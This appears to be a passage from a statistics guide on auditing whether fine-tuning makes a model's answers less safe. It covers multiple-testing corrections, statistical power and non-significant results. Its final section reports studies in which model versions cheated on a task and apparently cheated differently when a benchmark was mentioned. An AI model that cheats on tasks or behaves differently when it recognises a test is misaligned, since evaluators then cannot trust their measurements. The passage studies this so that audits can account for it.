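| 6 | 0.650 | 0.008 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni rejects the null hypothesis in one category, and Benjamini-Hochberg rejects it in four. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a team that wants a list of categories to investigate, since one false lead among many does little harm. Bonferroni is the safer choice if a single rejection would block a release or support a public claim.

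Any correction makes real shifts harder to find. With 18 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires nearly twice as many answers in each category to keep the same power. A team can split the 5% unequally, for example by reserving 3% for help with weapons and dividing the other 2% among the remaining categories, as long as it fixes the shares in advance.

### When nothing is significant

Splitting an audit into categories also leaves fewer answers for each test, so more of the non-rejections will be uninformative. In the Korean readings, for example, the author who read the answers had compared 94 pairs before the outside readers started, and had marked 1 base answer and 5 fine-tuned answers unsafe, which gives a p-value of 0.22. That non-rejection could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the whole rise came from classifier errors.

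If fine-tuning turned 7% of the answers from safe to unsafe and 1% from unsafe to safe, the share of unsafe answers would rise by 6 points. Comparing 94 pairs of answers would detect this rise only about 40% of the time. Nikkumbh and colleagues write that "not detected does not mean absent". A non-significant result in any category should come with the smallest shift that the test could reliably have found, or with an equivalence bound.

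### Prompts that look like tests

Every result so far concerns answers to test prompts, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. Comparing two models removes the problem only if both respond to being tested in the same way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment measuring how often two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable cheated on a task. The newer version cheated 23 points less often than the older one, and the gap was 46 points when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. Kaplan had judges rate how test-like each question looked. The most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, though Kaplan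 could not rule out an effect.
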